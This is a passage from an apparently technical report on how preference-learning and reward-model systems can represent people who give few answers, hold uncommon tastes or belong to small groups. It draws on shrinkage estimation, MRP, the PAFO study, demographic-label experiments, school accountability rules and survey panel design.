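The fix is to add up each person's probability of having a true score below zero. After n answers, the variance of the remaining uncertainty about a person's true score is 40/(n + 10). Suppose a man gives one answer of −8. His estimate is (−8 + 10)/11, or about +0.18, with a standard deviation of 1.9. There is a 46 per cent chance that his true score is below zero, so he adds 0.46 to the count for brief replies and 0.54 to the count for thorough ones. Someone whose only answer was +1 adds 0.30 to the count for brief replies. Over the whole population, the count for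 brief replies comes to 30.9 per cent, whether people give one answer or 30.

Adding up probabilities corrects the total but doesn't identify the dissenters. If the system has to choose one reply length for the man, it still has little information about which length he prefers.

Estimates can be good for individuals but poor for describing the group. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, point out that the estimates with the lowest squared error can be poor at showing how values are distributed or at ranking them. Miratrix, in *Plotting distributions of site-level impact estimates*, gives the example of ten schools with similar, fairly large measured benefits from a programme. A few of them probably do benefit that much, but nobody knows which, so the best estimate for each school is smaller than its measured benefit. Together, the ten estimates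 then show no school with a large benefit.

Miratrix simulated a trial at 100 sites, where the true effects had an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.34, and shrinking them toward the average reduced it to 0.13. Both sets of estimates had averages close to 0.20. Rescaling the shrunken estimates to match the model's estimate of the true spread gave a standard deviation of 0.21.

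Both repairs depend on knowing the shape of the population. When Miratrix repeated the test with lopsided effects, the stretched estimates had a standard deviation of 0.26 instead of the true 0.21, and their shape was still too close to a bell curve. In the lopsided population above, where 60 per cent prefer brief replies, a developer who counted probabilities but assumed a bell curve would put that share at about 31 per cent. A more flexible model could do better, but the developer would need repeated answers from at least some people to learn the true shape.

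### A hard cutoff or gradual weighting

A minimum-data rule is an alternative to shrinkage. In one version, the system uses the population average for anyone below the minimum and the person's own average for everyone else. The best minimum is k answers, where the two averages are equally accurate. The table gives the average squared error of each method in the slider example.

| Answers | Population average alone | Own average alone | Shrinkage |
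|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Shrinkage has the lowest error in every row. The difference is largest around the cutoff, where a hard rule has twice the error. Under a cutoff of ten, a person's ninth answer has no effect, and the tenth raises the weight on their own data from nothing to 100 per cent. Under shrinkage, the tenth answer raises it from 47 to 50 per cent. At one answer, the two approaches are nearly the same, because although shrinkage includes the person, 91 per cent of the estimate comes from everyone else.

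Another version of the rule excludes people below the minimum, which can distort a head count less than shrinkage does. Suppose half the population gives one answer each, the other half gives 30 each, and both halves have the same range of views. Counting everyone's shrunken estimates puts about 17 per cent of people below zero, when the true figure is 30.9 per cent. Excluding the people with one answer raises the estimate to 28 per cent, because shrinkage had moved nearly all of them to the majority side. If the two halves held different views, excluding one would cause the error described earlier. Counting probabilities instead of estimates includes everyone without adding false votes for the majority, but it still requires the right average to shrink toward.

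### How often people are on the other side

These problems with head counts arise only if a substantial share of people are on the opposite side from the average. If everyone's true score were positive, shrinkage could distort the estimates of how strongly they felt, but it would not hide any dissenters.

Higashi compared four models on ten public data sets, with about 20,000 raters, to test which of these situations is more common. Each model used shared features, such as how abstract or figurative an artwork is. In the simplest model, everyone had the same tastes. The second let people put more or less weight on each feature but not reverse its effect, and the third also allowed reversals. The fourth added personal reactions to particular items. Higashi measured how well each model predicted the ratings of people it had not been trained on.

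People judging faces mostly differed in emphasis. Allowing reversals improved predictions slightly in two face data sets and hardly at all in the others. Higashi also estimated people's weights directly from their ratings. In the attractiveness ratings mentioned earlier, only 1.6 per cent of people had weights that, overall, pointed away from the population's. Among 60 people who had each rated 5,500 faces, nobody had weights like that.

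Artworks gave a different result. Higashi looked at the direction in which 553 raters differed most, which closely tracked whether they preferred abstract or figurative art. In that direction, 28 per cent of raters fell on the opposite side of zero from the population. These raters were the tail of a single hump of scores rather than a separate group, since the population's position was 0.62 standard deviations from zero. The slider population is similar, with an average half a standard deviation from zero and 30.9 per cent of people on the other side.

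Photographs fell in between. In one data set, 29 per cent of raters were on the opposite side of the main disagreement, preferring still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and buildings that most people liked, but none had tastes opposite to the population's overall. Raters agreed least about jokes, yet allowing reversals helped little there, so weak agreement does not by itself mean that many people have opposite tastes.

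The share of people with opposite tastes also depends on who is asked. In a second data set, 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Only 3.1 per cent had weights that pointed away from their population's overall weights, compared with 9.6 per cent of the first sample. Learning personal weights also improved predictions much less than in the first sample, and the smaller sample size did not explain the difference. Higashi could not tell whether the difference came from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. The same 129 people also rated fashion and landscape images, and those with reversed tastes in art were no more likely than the others to have them in fashion or landscapes.

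A developer would need many answers from each person to find out how common such reversals are in preferences about chatbot replies. For artworks, allowing reversals improved predictions by 0.011 on a correlation scale with 20 ratings from each newcomer, and by 0.021 with 100 ratings. A test limited to 20 ratings per person would therefore have shown only about half of the benefit.

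## Are small groups and people with uncommon preferences learned less accurately?

Reward models often predict people with uncommon preferences less accurately, even when those people have given as many answers as everyone else. A small group's average is hard to estimate, but a system may still predict the group's individual members well.

### Few answers, uncommon preferences and small groups

A person can have given few answers, hold uncommon preferences or belong to a small group, and any one of these can be true without the others. A woman who has answered two comparisons and likes what most people like is a low-volume rater, but a pooled model already predicts her choices well. A man who has answered 500 comparisons and wants every reply in verse has supplied plenty of data about a taste that few people share. If three of the 10,000 raters in a data set come from the Faroe Islands,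 their tastes may be ordinary, but they are still a sparse-data group, meaning the group has too few members or answers in the data for anyone to estimate its preferences reliably from those answers alone.

These problems have different remedies. If the woman's tastes turned out to be unusual, she would have to answer more comparisons. The man has already answered enough, but he needs a model that uses his answers. Learning what Faroese people in general prefer requires either asking more Faroese people or assuming that they resemble some other group.

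### Equal data, unequal accuracy

These conditions tend to occur together in real data, but a simulation can hold one of them fixed. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave every simulated user 20 comparisons, so any gap in accuracy could not come from some users having answered fewer.

They ran two tests. The first used 100 simulated PersonalLLM users, each a weighted mixture of ten reward models. Zhao and colleagues measured how common a user's preferences were with a support rate:

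support rate = times that other users agree with this user's choices / (this user's choices × number of other users)

A user's support rate is the share of times that other users agreed with that user's choices. For example, if a user makes 20 choices and the 99 other users agree 1,188 times out of a possible 1,980, the rate is 60 per cent. The 15 users with the lowest rates formed the minority. Nearly all of each user's weight fell on a single reward model, and each reward model had about ten users on average, so the minority had low support mainly because they disagreed with the others rather than because few people were like them.

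In the other test, on a data set called DSP, each of 500 users wanted replies in one of five styles. Of these users, 60 per cent wanted academic replies, 25 per cent wanted business replies, and 5 per cent wanted each of the entertainment, literary and ordinary styles. A user's support rate was the share of users who wanted the same style, so in this test having an uncommon preference was the same as belonging to a small group.

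The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are personalised methods. VPL and GPO infer a user's tastes from examples of their choices, while P-RLHF learns a separate set of numbers for each user. The last four rows, explained below, show attempts to reduce the gap.

| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
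|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Penalty for unequal results | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

GPO did far worse than a coin toss for minority users in both tests, usually predicting the opposite of what they chose. On PersonalLLM, VPL and GPO did worse for minority users than the pooled model did. P-RLHF did much better, but it still left a gap of 19 points on PersonalLLM and 9 on DSP. All of these users had supplied training data, so the results don't cover newcomers.

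### Why training favours common preferences

The DSP figures follow almost directly from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each comparison pairs a user's preferred style with one of the other four, chosen at random. In comparisons between academic and literary replies, academic users outnumber literary users by 12 to 1, so the pooled model learns to score the academic reply higher by ln(12), about 2.5. It also ranks business replies above the three rarer styles, which it scores equally.

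For a literary user, a perfectly fitted pooled model is therefore wrong whenever the alternative is academic or business, and right half the time when it is one of the other two styles. Its overall accuracy is 25 per cent for literary users and 93 per cent for majority users. The measured figures, 31.5 and 78.8 per cent, are both closer to 50, probably because the real model did not always identify the styles correctly.

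A personalised model could avoid these mistakes because it has information about who is choosing. But training adjusts it to reduce the total penalty over everyone's answers. Reducing literary users' average penalty by 1 would lower the overall average by 0.05, while reducing academic users' average penalty by only 0.1 would lower it by 0.06. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to this imbalance, because common preferences produce more frequent and more consistent corrections during training. This explanation fits all the models, but it doesn't account for why the gap is so much smaller for P-RLHF than for VPL and GPO. Storing separate numbers for each known user, as P-RLHF does, may make an unusual taste easier to retain.

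### What reweighting and PAFO recover

The minority users' answers contained enough information to predict their choices well. When Zhao and colleagues trained the P-RLHF model further on minority users alone, it predicted 86.7 per cent of their choices on PersonalLLM, close to the 89.3 per cent that P-RLHF had achieved for the majority. But the model became much worse at predicting the majority's choices, and its accuracy for them fell to 49.4 per cent on DSP.

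Reweighting is a milder remedy that gives each minority answer 1.1 to 1.3 times the normal weight when adding up the penalty. Compared with P-RLHF, this raised minority accuracy by three points in both tests. Majority accuracy rose slightly on PersonalLLM but fell two points on DSP, where the majority makes up 85 per cent of users, so overall accuracy on DSP fell from 77.1 to 75.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues reported the weight that did least harm to the majority, so a heavier one might have helped the minority more while harming the majority more.

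Their own method, PAFO, first trains a model on everyone, then creates a specialist by training a copy further on the minority's answers. If there are several minority groups, it trains a separate specialist for each. A final model learns to reproduce the original model's score differences on majority users' comparisons and the specialist's on minority users' comparisons, while also fitting the users' actual choices. PAFO raised minority accuracy by about five points over P-RLHF in both tests, without reducing accuracy for the majority.

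PAFO's advantage over reweighting is less certain on PersonalLLM, where the difference between 73.3 and 75.0 per cent is five answers out of 300 (20 test answers from each of 15 minority users). The evidence is stronger on DSP, which had 75 minority users.

Once trained, the PAFO model doesn't need group labels, but the developer must know during training which users are in the minority. Zhao and colleagues knew this because they had created artificial users. A company with real users would have to infer it from their answers, which is hardest for people with unusual tastes who have given few answers.

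### Near-equal accuracy across clusters of real users

Zhang and colleagues, whose model writes a description of each person before scoring replies, found almost no gap of this kind on PRISM, the data set of real conversations. They converted the descriptions into numbers and sorted them into 50 clusters of similar preferences. The clusters contained between 18 and 930 choices, with a median of 105.

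The model predicted 65.3 per cent of all choices correctly. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the accuracy for each cluster, giving every cluster equal weight, the figure was 65.2 per cent. It would have been clearly lower if the model had been much less accurate for small clusters. By comparison, the accuracy of a large pooled model fell from 63.4 to 60.6 per cent when averaged the same way.

Accuracy in individual clusters ranged from 58 to 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of four points. Chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy of a cluster of 105 choices by nearly five points, so most of this variation could be noise. For the same reason, the test could have missed a real shortfall of several points in any one small cluster.

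These results do not contradict PAFO's, because the two teams measured different things. PAFO's support rate depends on how often other people would make the same choices, whereas Zhang and colleagues grouped people by what the model had written about them. If the model mistook someone with rare tastes for a typical user, that person would join a large cluster, and the model's errors about them would be hidden in that cluster's average. People in a small cluster, such as those who particularly value philosophical depth, may also agree with the majority about most pairs of replies.

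Real preferences also overlap more than DSP's five styles do. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models with no information about the user predicted 70 to 75 per cent of preferences, because people's individual requirements included things that nearly everyone wants, such as clear structure. A model given each user's requirements was right about 98 to 99 per cent of the time. On data like these, a system can reach similar, moderate accuracy for everyone without learning anyone's unusual preferences. On PRISM, Zhang and colleagues' model beat a pooled model of the same size by only two points.

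Nobody can calculate PAFO's support rate directly for PRISM, because PRISM's participants had separate conversations and did not judge the same pairs. A developer could approximate it by using half of each person's choices to find the people whom the pooled model predicts badly, then using the other half to test whether personalisation helps them.

### Estimating a small group by borrowing from others

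Sometimes a developer wants to know what a group prefers on average, not what each member prefers. A model can be right about the whole population and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 per cent prefer option A and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that reversed the two figures would still correctly predict that 50 per cent of the population prefers A.

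Dividing people into smaller groups reveals such differences but leaves fewer answers in each group. Statisticians have long faced this problem with small towns and small sections of the population. They use small-area estimation, which combines a group's own answers with information from similar groups. In opinion research, a common version is multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP).

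MRP starts by dividing the population into cells, such as rural women over 70 without a degree. *Voting patterns in 2016* (2018), which used the method to study the US presidential election, combined six characteristics to produce 33,561 cells. Most polls have fewer respondents than that, so many cells have one respondent or none. A statistical model then estimates support in every cell from the survey answers of women, older people, rural people and so on. If a cell has respondents of its own, their answers move the estimate away from the prediction based on its characteristics alone, and more respondents move it further. This is shrinkage again, but toward that prediction instead of a single average.

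Suppose six people in a cell answer and five of them, or 83 per cent, prefer brief replies. Data from people with similar characteristics suggest 58 per cent. If the two figures would get equal weight with 20 respondents in the cell, then with six the cell's own figure gets a weight of 6/26, and the combined estimate is 64 per cent.

The last step uses census counts to combine the cells:

support in a group = sum of (people in each cell × estimated support in that cell) / people in the group

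Weighting each group's answers by its share of the population corrects for a survey that reached too many people of one kind. Suppose 60 per cent of 800 young respondents and 30 per cent of 200 older respondents support brief replies. The survey average is 54 per cent, but if the population is half young and half old, the corrected figure is 45 per cent.

The method relies on the assumption that the people who answered in each cell are like those who did not. It also works poorly for a small group whose views differ from what its characteristics would predict. If the views of rural women over 70 without a degree differ from what their age, sex, location and education would each suggest, six respondents are too few to show the difference, and the estimate will stay close to the prediction. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating such assumptions, reporting how many people are in each cell and checking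 whether finer groups differ.

### Toward the group's average or everyone's?

A developer can use group averages to estimate individuals too. In the earlier slider example, a woman's true position was −2 and her five answers got a weight of one third. Shrinking toward the population average of +1 gave an expected estimate of 0. If she belongs to a group whose average is −1, shrinking toward that average instead gives an expected estimate of −1.33, which is on the correct side of zero.

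But a man in the same group may have a true score of +2. Shrinking his estimate toward the population gives +1.33, while shrinking it toward his group gives 0, so the system would understate his preference because of his group membership. A multilevel model combines the two approaches by pulling each person's estimate toward their group's and each group's estimate toward the population's. The pull toward the group should be stronger when group membership accounts for more of the variation between people.

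### Do demographic labels predict individual judgements?

Demographic groups seem to account for very little of how people's judgements of text differ. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 judgements, made by 5,002 people, of whether online comments were toxic. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Their basic model had a separate component for each person. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random.

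Predictions were no better with the real groups than with shuffled ones. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives toxic and non-toxic judgements equal weight. For women, it was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For the 23 non-binary raters, the corresponding scores were 56.3, 56.8 and 58.0, but they varied too much between runs for the differences to be meaningful. The lower scores also don't show that non-binary people are harder to predict than women, because the two groups had mostly judged different comments.

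Everyone in that data had given at least 20 judgements, so the experiment shows that labels add little to a person's own answers, but they might still help with someone who has given none. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 2,614 raters and five tasks, including judging how polite an email was and how offensive a comment was. They trained a language model on the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number for the rater.

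For raters in the training data, demographic details improved predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more, and using both was no better than using ID numbers alone. For new raters, demographic details made almost no difference. Among known raters, they helped mainly with those whose combination of details was unique in the test data. A description that fits only one person works like an ID number, so the model had apparently learned how particular people judged, not how their groups did. Demographic labels may therefore seem to help with people from rare combinations of groups when the improvement actually comes from those people's own earlier answers.

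Demographic labels can still be informative about a group's average, even when they explain little of the variation between individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that no single characteristic explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. But individual differences mostly cancel out in an average, while a difference shared by the whole group does not. If group membership explains 5 per cent of the variation, averaging 100 members reduces the other 95 per cent to about 1 per cent of the original variation and leaves the 5 per cent unchanged.

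Telling language models about raters' demographics fitted this pattern. It barely changed their accuracy on individual judgements, but it reduced the squared error of predicted group averages from 0.263 to about 0.23, and of population averages from 0.191 to about 0.13. Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. A model that sees only the text will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its average will often be close to 0 or 1. Even random variation between raters would bring that average closer to a typical split. Models that received demographic details without instructions to reason about them gained nearly as much on this measure, although Wang and colleagues found that these models' adjustments for demographics were rarely informative. A control with shuffled labels, like the one in the 2023 study, would help to show how much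 of the improvement comes from the demographic information itself.

These figures suggest that shrinking a person's estimate toward the average of their demographic group would make it only slightly more accurate. If a group accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in the slider example, knowing its exact average reduces the expected squared error for someone with five answers from 2.67 to 2.58. The developer also has to estimate that average. If members give five answers each, the group needs 59 members before its average should get as much weight as the population's. If membership accounted for 30 per cent of the variation, nine members would be enough. Groups formed around a shared taste may come closer to 30 per cent than groups based on age or education.

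Language models are not always less accurate when they imitate small groups. General-purpose models in *AlignSurvey* (2025) were less accurate for people aged 76 and over, rural residents and people on low incomes, but *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors for groups that make up a larger share of the population.

### Minimum group sizes in schools and official statistics

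Researchers who compare groups often leave out the smallest ones. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used three of the same five tasks to test whether language models match the judgements of different groups. It excluded non-binary raters, Hispanic or Latino raters, people who had not finished high school and people aged 70 or over, because each category had too few raters for a stable estimate. Hispanic and Latino people were a small group in the data even though they make up nearly a fifth of the US population.

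The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, held American schools accountable for the test results of separate groups of pupils, including racial and ethnic groups, so that a good average could not hide a group that was doing badly. States could set a minimum group size, below which a school did not have to meet targets for that group. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced the law in 2015, kept this arrangement and requires each state to use the same minimum for every group. Most states have chosen a minimum between 10 and 30 pupils.

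A minimum group size limits random error and protects pupils' privacy. If half of all similar pupils would pass a test in the long run, chance will typically shift the pass rate by 16 percentage points in a group of ten, but by 9 points in a group of 30. Publishing the average for three pupils could also reveal their individual marks. But a minimum excludes some groups more than others. In 2006 the Associated Press calculated that schools were leaving the scores of about 1.9 million pupils, or one in 14, out of the racial categories, including fewer than 2 per cent of white pupils' scores and nearly half of American Indian pupils' scores.

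The missing pupils still counted in their school's overall result, but the school was not held responsible for their results as a group. The rule can also hide a sizeable group when its members are spread across many schools. If 20 schools in a district each have eight American Indian pupils, a minimum of ten leaves all 160 out of the school-level group results, although their combined pass rate would be accurate to within about four points.

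The National Congress of American Indians has described Native Americans as the "Asterisk Nation" because tables of official statistics often have an asterisk in place of their figure, meaning that the sample was too small or the margin of error too wide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, did not publish a monthly unemployment rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives until February 2022, although they had been answering the survey all along. The first figure, for January, was 11.1 per cent, more than twice the national rate.

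Printing an asterisk in place of a noisy estimate keeps readers from treating the number as fact, but it also hides what the data could support. Even a wide range, such as 8 to 14 per cent, can show that a group's unemployment rate is well above a national rate of 4 per cent. Combining several months of data would narrow the range, but the estimate would then reflect changes more slowly.

### Fairness guarantees with a minimum share

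Some mathematical guarantees of fair treatment have a similar minimum. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes a training method that limits a model's error for any group that makes up at least a chosen share of the population, without knowing who belongs to which group.

As a simplified example, suppose a model serves 1,000 people and is wrong 30 per cent of the time about the 100 it predicts worst. No group of 100 or more people can have a higher average error rate than that, but a group of ten can. If the model mispredicts ten of those 100 people every time and the other 90 about 22 per cent of the time, the average is still 30 per cent. Training that lowers this average would help the ten only to the extent that they affect it.

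*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) replaces the cutoff with a sliding scale. Roughly, it multiplies the gap between a group's error rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and requires the result to stay below a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up half the population may have a gap of at most two percentage points, and a group of 5 per cent may have a gap of 20. A group of 1 per cent may have a gap of 100 points, so the rule does not protect it.

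As with the school rules, part of the reason is statistical. Estimating a group's error rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes up to about 385 of its members. A random sample would need about 3,850 people to include that many from a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, and about 385,000 for a group that makes up 0.1 per cent. A developer who already knows which group to check can recruit 385 of its members directly. A group's share of the population therefore matters most when nobody has thought to name the group, as can happen with people who share only an uncommon preference.

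## What can be done for people who have given few answers or none?

Developers can give people who answered once or twice an equal say without collecting more data from them. To learn what those people want, or what people who never answered want, developers have to ask better questions, invite more people or predict the missing answers. So far, predictions have been most accurate for people who had already spent hours describing themselves.

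### Counting people instead of answers

A developer can give every rater equal weight by dividing the weight of each answer by the number of answers its author gave. During reward-model training, the penalty on each comparison from a person who made 50 is then a fiftieth of its usual size, while the penalty on a person's only comparison is unchanged. In the earlier example of 20 heavy users and 80 occasional ones, equal weighting puts support for brief replies at the true figure of 35 per cent, rather than the 68 per cent that pooling gave.

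The cost is extra noise, because a single answer says little about the person who gave it:

variance of the average = sum over raters of (variance between people + noise variance / that rater's answers) / (number of raters)²

Suppose again that half the raters give 30 answers each and have an average true score of +2, while the other half give one answer each and average 0. The true average is +1, but the pooled average, which weights every answer equally, is 1.94. If there are 100 raters, with a variance of 4 between people in each half and a noise variance of 40, the mean of one person's 30 answers has a variance of 5.3 and a single answer has a variance of 44. An average that weights every person equally typically misses the true average by 0.50, and the people who answered once account for 89 per cent of its variance. The pooled average typically varies by only 0.32, but it varies around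 1.94. With 10,000 raters, the typical variation falls to 0.05 for the equally weighted average and 0.03 for the pooled average, which is still 0.94 too high.

A compromise is to weight each person by n/(n + k), the same weight that shrinkage gives to a person's own answers. This minimizes noise when people's views are unrelated to how much they answer. Here the two are related, and the compromise gives an average of 1.78, which keeps most of the error. Equal weighting is therefore better when there are many raters and the frequent ones may hold different views from the rest.

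Equal weighting also changes how someone could manipulate the result. A person who could gain influence under pooling by answering 50 times would instead have to open 50 accounts, so equal weighting works only if the developer can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

### Weighting for people who are missing

People who gave no answers still have no influence under equal weighting. The usual correction, described earlier for surveys, is to give more weight to raters from groups that took part less.

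Weighting fails when the people who answered differ from others in the same group. Suppose a population has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people. Of the younger people, 100 answer, and 60 per cent of them support a proposal, compared with 40 per cent of the 900 who don't answer. Of the older people, 400 answer, and support is 30 per cent among both those who answer and those who don't. Support in the whole population is 36 per cent, which the unweighted answers happen to match. Weighting by age raises the estimate to 45 per cent, because it treats the 100 younger people who answered as typical of the other 900.

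Weighting removes an error only if the characteristic used is related both to whether people take part and to what they prefer. Age, gender and education explain little of how people judge text, as the previous section showed, so weighting by them may change little. How often someone uses the chatbot could matter more, and a company may know that even for users who have never answered a comparison. If nobody in a group has answered, the developer has no answers from that group to give more weight.

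### Choosing better questions for one person

A system learns more from a person who will answer only five questions if it chooses those questions well. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested UserAlign, a method that chooses questions for one request at a time.

UserAlign learns what a person prefers by asking her to choose between pairs of responses. If she asks what to cook for dinner, a language model writes 20 suggestions, and a second program describes each one with 64 numbers. UserAlign looks for weights on those numbers that fit her choices. Each pair contains the suggestion that currently looks best and the one that could still beat it by the most under weights that fit her choices so far. Each choice rules out more weights, and the search stops when no other suggestion could be much better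 than the current best. The 64 numbers come from a general-purpose text model rather than other raters' preferences, so the method does not require anyone else to share her tastes.

UserAlign is fast because it treats every answer as free of error, so a careless click can rule out the weights that best describe a person. If later answers contradict that click and no weights fit all the answers, the method falls back on a single best estimate. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people usually have clear, stable preferences during a short session about one task.

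The test involved 960 people recruited online. Some played a character described to them, and the others chose for themselves. After the comparisons, each person judged the selected suggestion against the model's ordinary reply. The table shows how often people who chose for themselves preferred the selected suggestion.

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Randomly chosen pairs | Random suggestion, no comparisons |
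|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 20 suggestions | 5 | 79% | 73% | 44% |
| Food, 20 suggestions | 10 | 86% | 77% | 44% |
| Images, 40 options | 10 | 80% | 78% | 42% |
| Images, 40 options | 20 | 82% | 79% | 42% |

Most of the benefit came from asking questions, whichever method was used. Each figure for the two questioning methods is based on 120 people, so the differences between the methods on images could easily be chance, and the nine-point difference on food is borderline. Among people playing a character, UserAlign led by 11 points on food after ten comparisons, but a role may be easier to follow consistently than one's own taste.

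A session took about seven and a half minutes and cost $1.80. The method starts over with every request, so the woman's ten answers about dinner don't help with her next question. PReF, discussed earlier, also chooses informative pairs, but the weights it learns carry over to other requests.

### Choosing questions that protect groups

Careful questioning can also help when the aim is to summarise what a whole population thinks. If 51 per cent of the participants in a Polis consultation agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, a list of the most popular statements will come entirely from the first set. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne et al., 2022) applies a standard called justified representation. If a group makes up at least 1/k of the participants and its members all agree with a particular statement, a list of k statements must include something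 that at least one of them agrees with. With 1,000 participants and a list of ten, the standard protects any such group of 100 or more. The paper also uses stronger versions, which entitle larger groups to more representation.

This standard is hard to meet when most votes are missing. Taiwan's consultation on ride-sharing had 197 statements, and participants voted on about 11 each. Suppose half the participants agree only with statement A, and the other half agree only with statements B and C. A fair list of two must include A. But all three statements have 50 per cent support, so the system can tell them apart only if some people vote on at least two of them. The 197 statements form 19,306 pairs, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter.

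Halpern and colleagues prove that deciding in advance which statements to show people is impractical. For some list lengths, the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements multiplies the participants by at least about 2,000.

Their alternative chooses statements as votes come in. It starts with a provisional list and shows each new participant that list plus some other statements. Each participant adds 1 to the list's score for the first statement on it that they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A new statement therefore raises the score most if it appeals to people who agree with little or nothing on the list. The method adds that statement and drops the one whose removal lowers the score least.

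The number of participants required now grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but the proof's worst case is still very large. For 197 statements, a list of five, 20 votes per person and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gives an upper limit of about 4.3 billion participants. If only groups twice as large are protected, the limit falls to about 13 million.

Real consultations needed far fewer votes. Halpern and colleagues used data from 13 Polis consultations, each with between 87 and 1,000 voters. A refined version of the method, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising statements more often, produced a list that passed their check in 83 per cent of tests. A list of the most popular statements passed in 62 per cent, even when it was chosen using every vote. In a separate test on Reddit votes, about a quarter of voters agreed with at most one of the ten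 most popular comments.

The Polis tests were somewhat artificial. Halpern and colleagues had to fill in missing votes with predictions before running the tests, and they gave everyone 20 votes, nearly twice the average in the Taiwanese consultation. The standard also has a minimum group size, since a group of 5 per cent is not entitled to a place on a list of ten.

### Inviting a random panel

A random panel can reach some people who would otherwise never take part, which better questions cannot do. The organiser invites randomly selected members of the population and pays those who agree to answer regularly. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, runs such a panel and pays an average of $11 per survey. Each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, so there is little to gain from cheating. By contrast, on websites where anyone can sign up for paid surveys,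 someone running several automated accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month.

Most people invited at random still don't take part. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the panel members selected for a survey in May and June 2026 responded. The response rate was 3 per cent once Pew counted everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the same two rates for a survey in February. Random invitation stops the most eager people from selecting themselves, but the pollster still has to correct for the missing 97 per cent by weighting, which has the weakness described above.

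Unequal weights also make the results noisier. The survey in May and June had 9,750 respondents and a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.0, and one of about 4,900 people would have a margin of 1.4. For 299 women aged 18 to 29 in another survey, Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 7.1 points, compared with 5.7 for a simple random sample of the same size.

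### Three ways to collect 9,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can afford 9,000 comparisons from a random panel. The table compares three ways to divide them, using standard margins of error. The first margin is for a vote between two replies, and the last row assumes a half-weight number of 10.

| | 9,000 people, 1 answer each | 4,500 people, 2 each | 300 people, 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for the population (points) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
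| Expected members of a group that is 2% of the population | 180 | 90 | 6 |
| Margin for that group (points) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 40 |
| Weight on a person's own answers | 9% | 17% | 75% |

Asking 9,000 people once each gives the most accurate vote share and the most information about small groups. But it gives almost no information about any one person, and it cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from inconsistent answering (see the section on single answers).

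Asking 4,500 people twice, instead of 9,000 people once, widens the margin of error by about half a point. Asking about the same pair of replies both times shows how much people differ in lasting ways, while asking about different pairs shows which preferences tend to go together. Two answers are still too few to describe most individuals.

With 30 answers from each of 300 people, a developer can start to learn personal weights and test how well they predict. But a panel of that size will include only about six members of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, and it has a 22 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.5 per cent.

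The margins for 4,500 and 300 people assume that each person would give the same answer every time. If people's chances of choosing A were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, repeated answers would average out some of the noise, and the margins would be 1.2 and 3.4 points.

The choice also depends on how many questions the developer has. If 9,000 people each answer one of 30 questions, every question gets 300 answers and a margin of error of 5.7 points. Having 300 people answer all 30 questions gives the same margin for each and also shows how the answers are related. But an unlucky sample of 300 would distort all 30 results in the same direction.

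A developer could also mix the designs by asking 6,000 randomly chosen people once, 600 twice and 60 thirty times. That uses 9,000 comparisons and reaches 6,660 people, with a margin of about 1.2 points. The 60 people asked thirty times are enough for a rough check on personal predictions, but not for learning about rare tastes.

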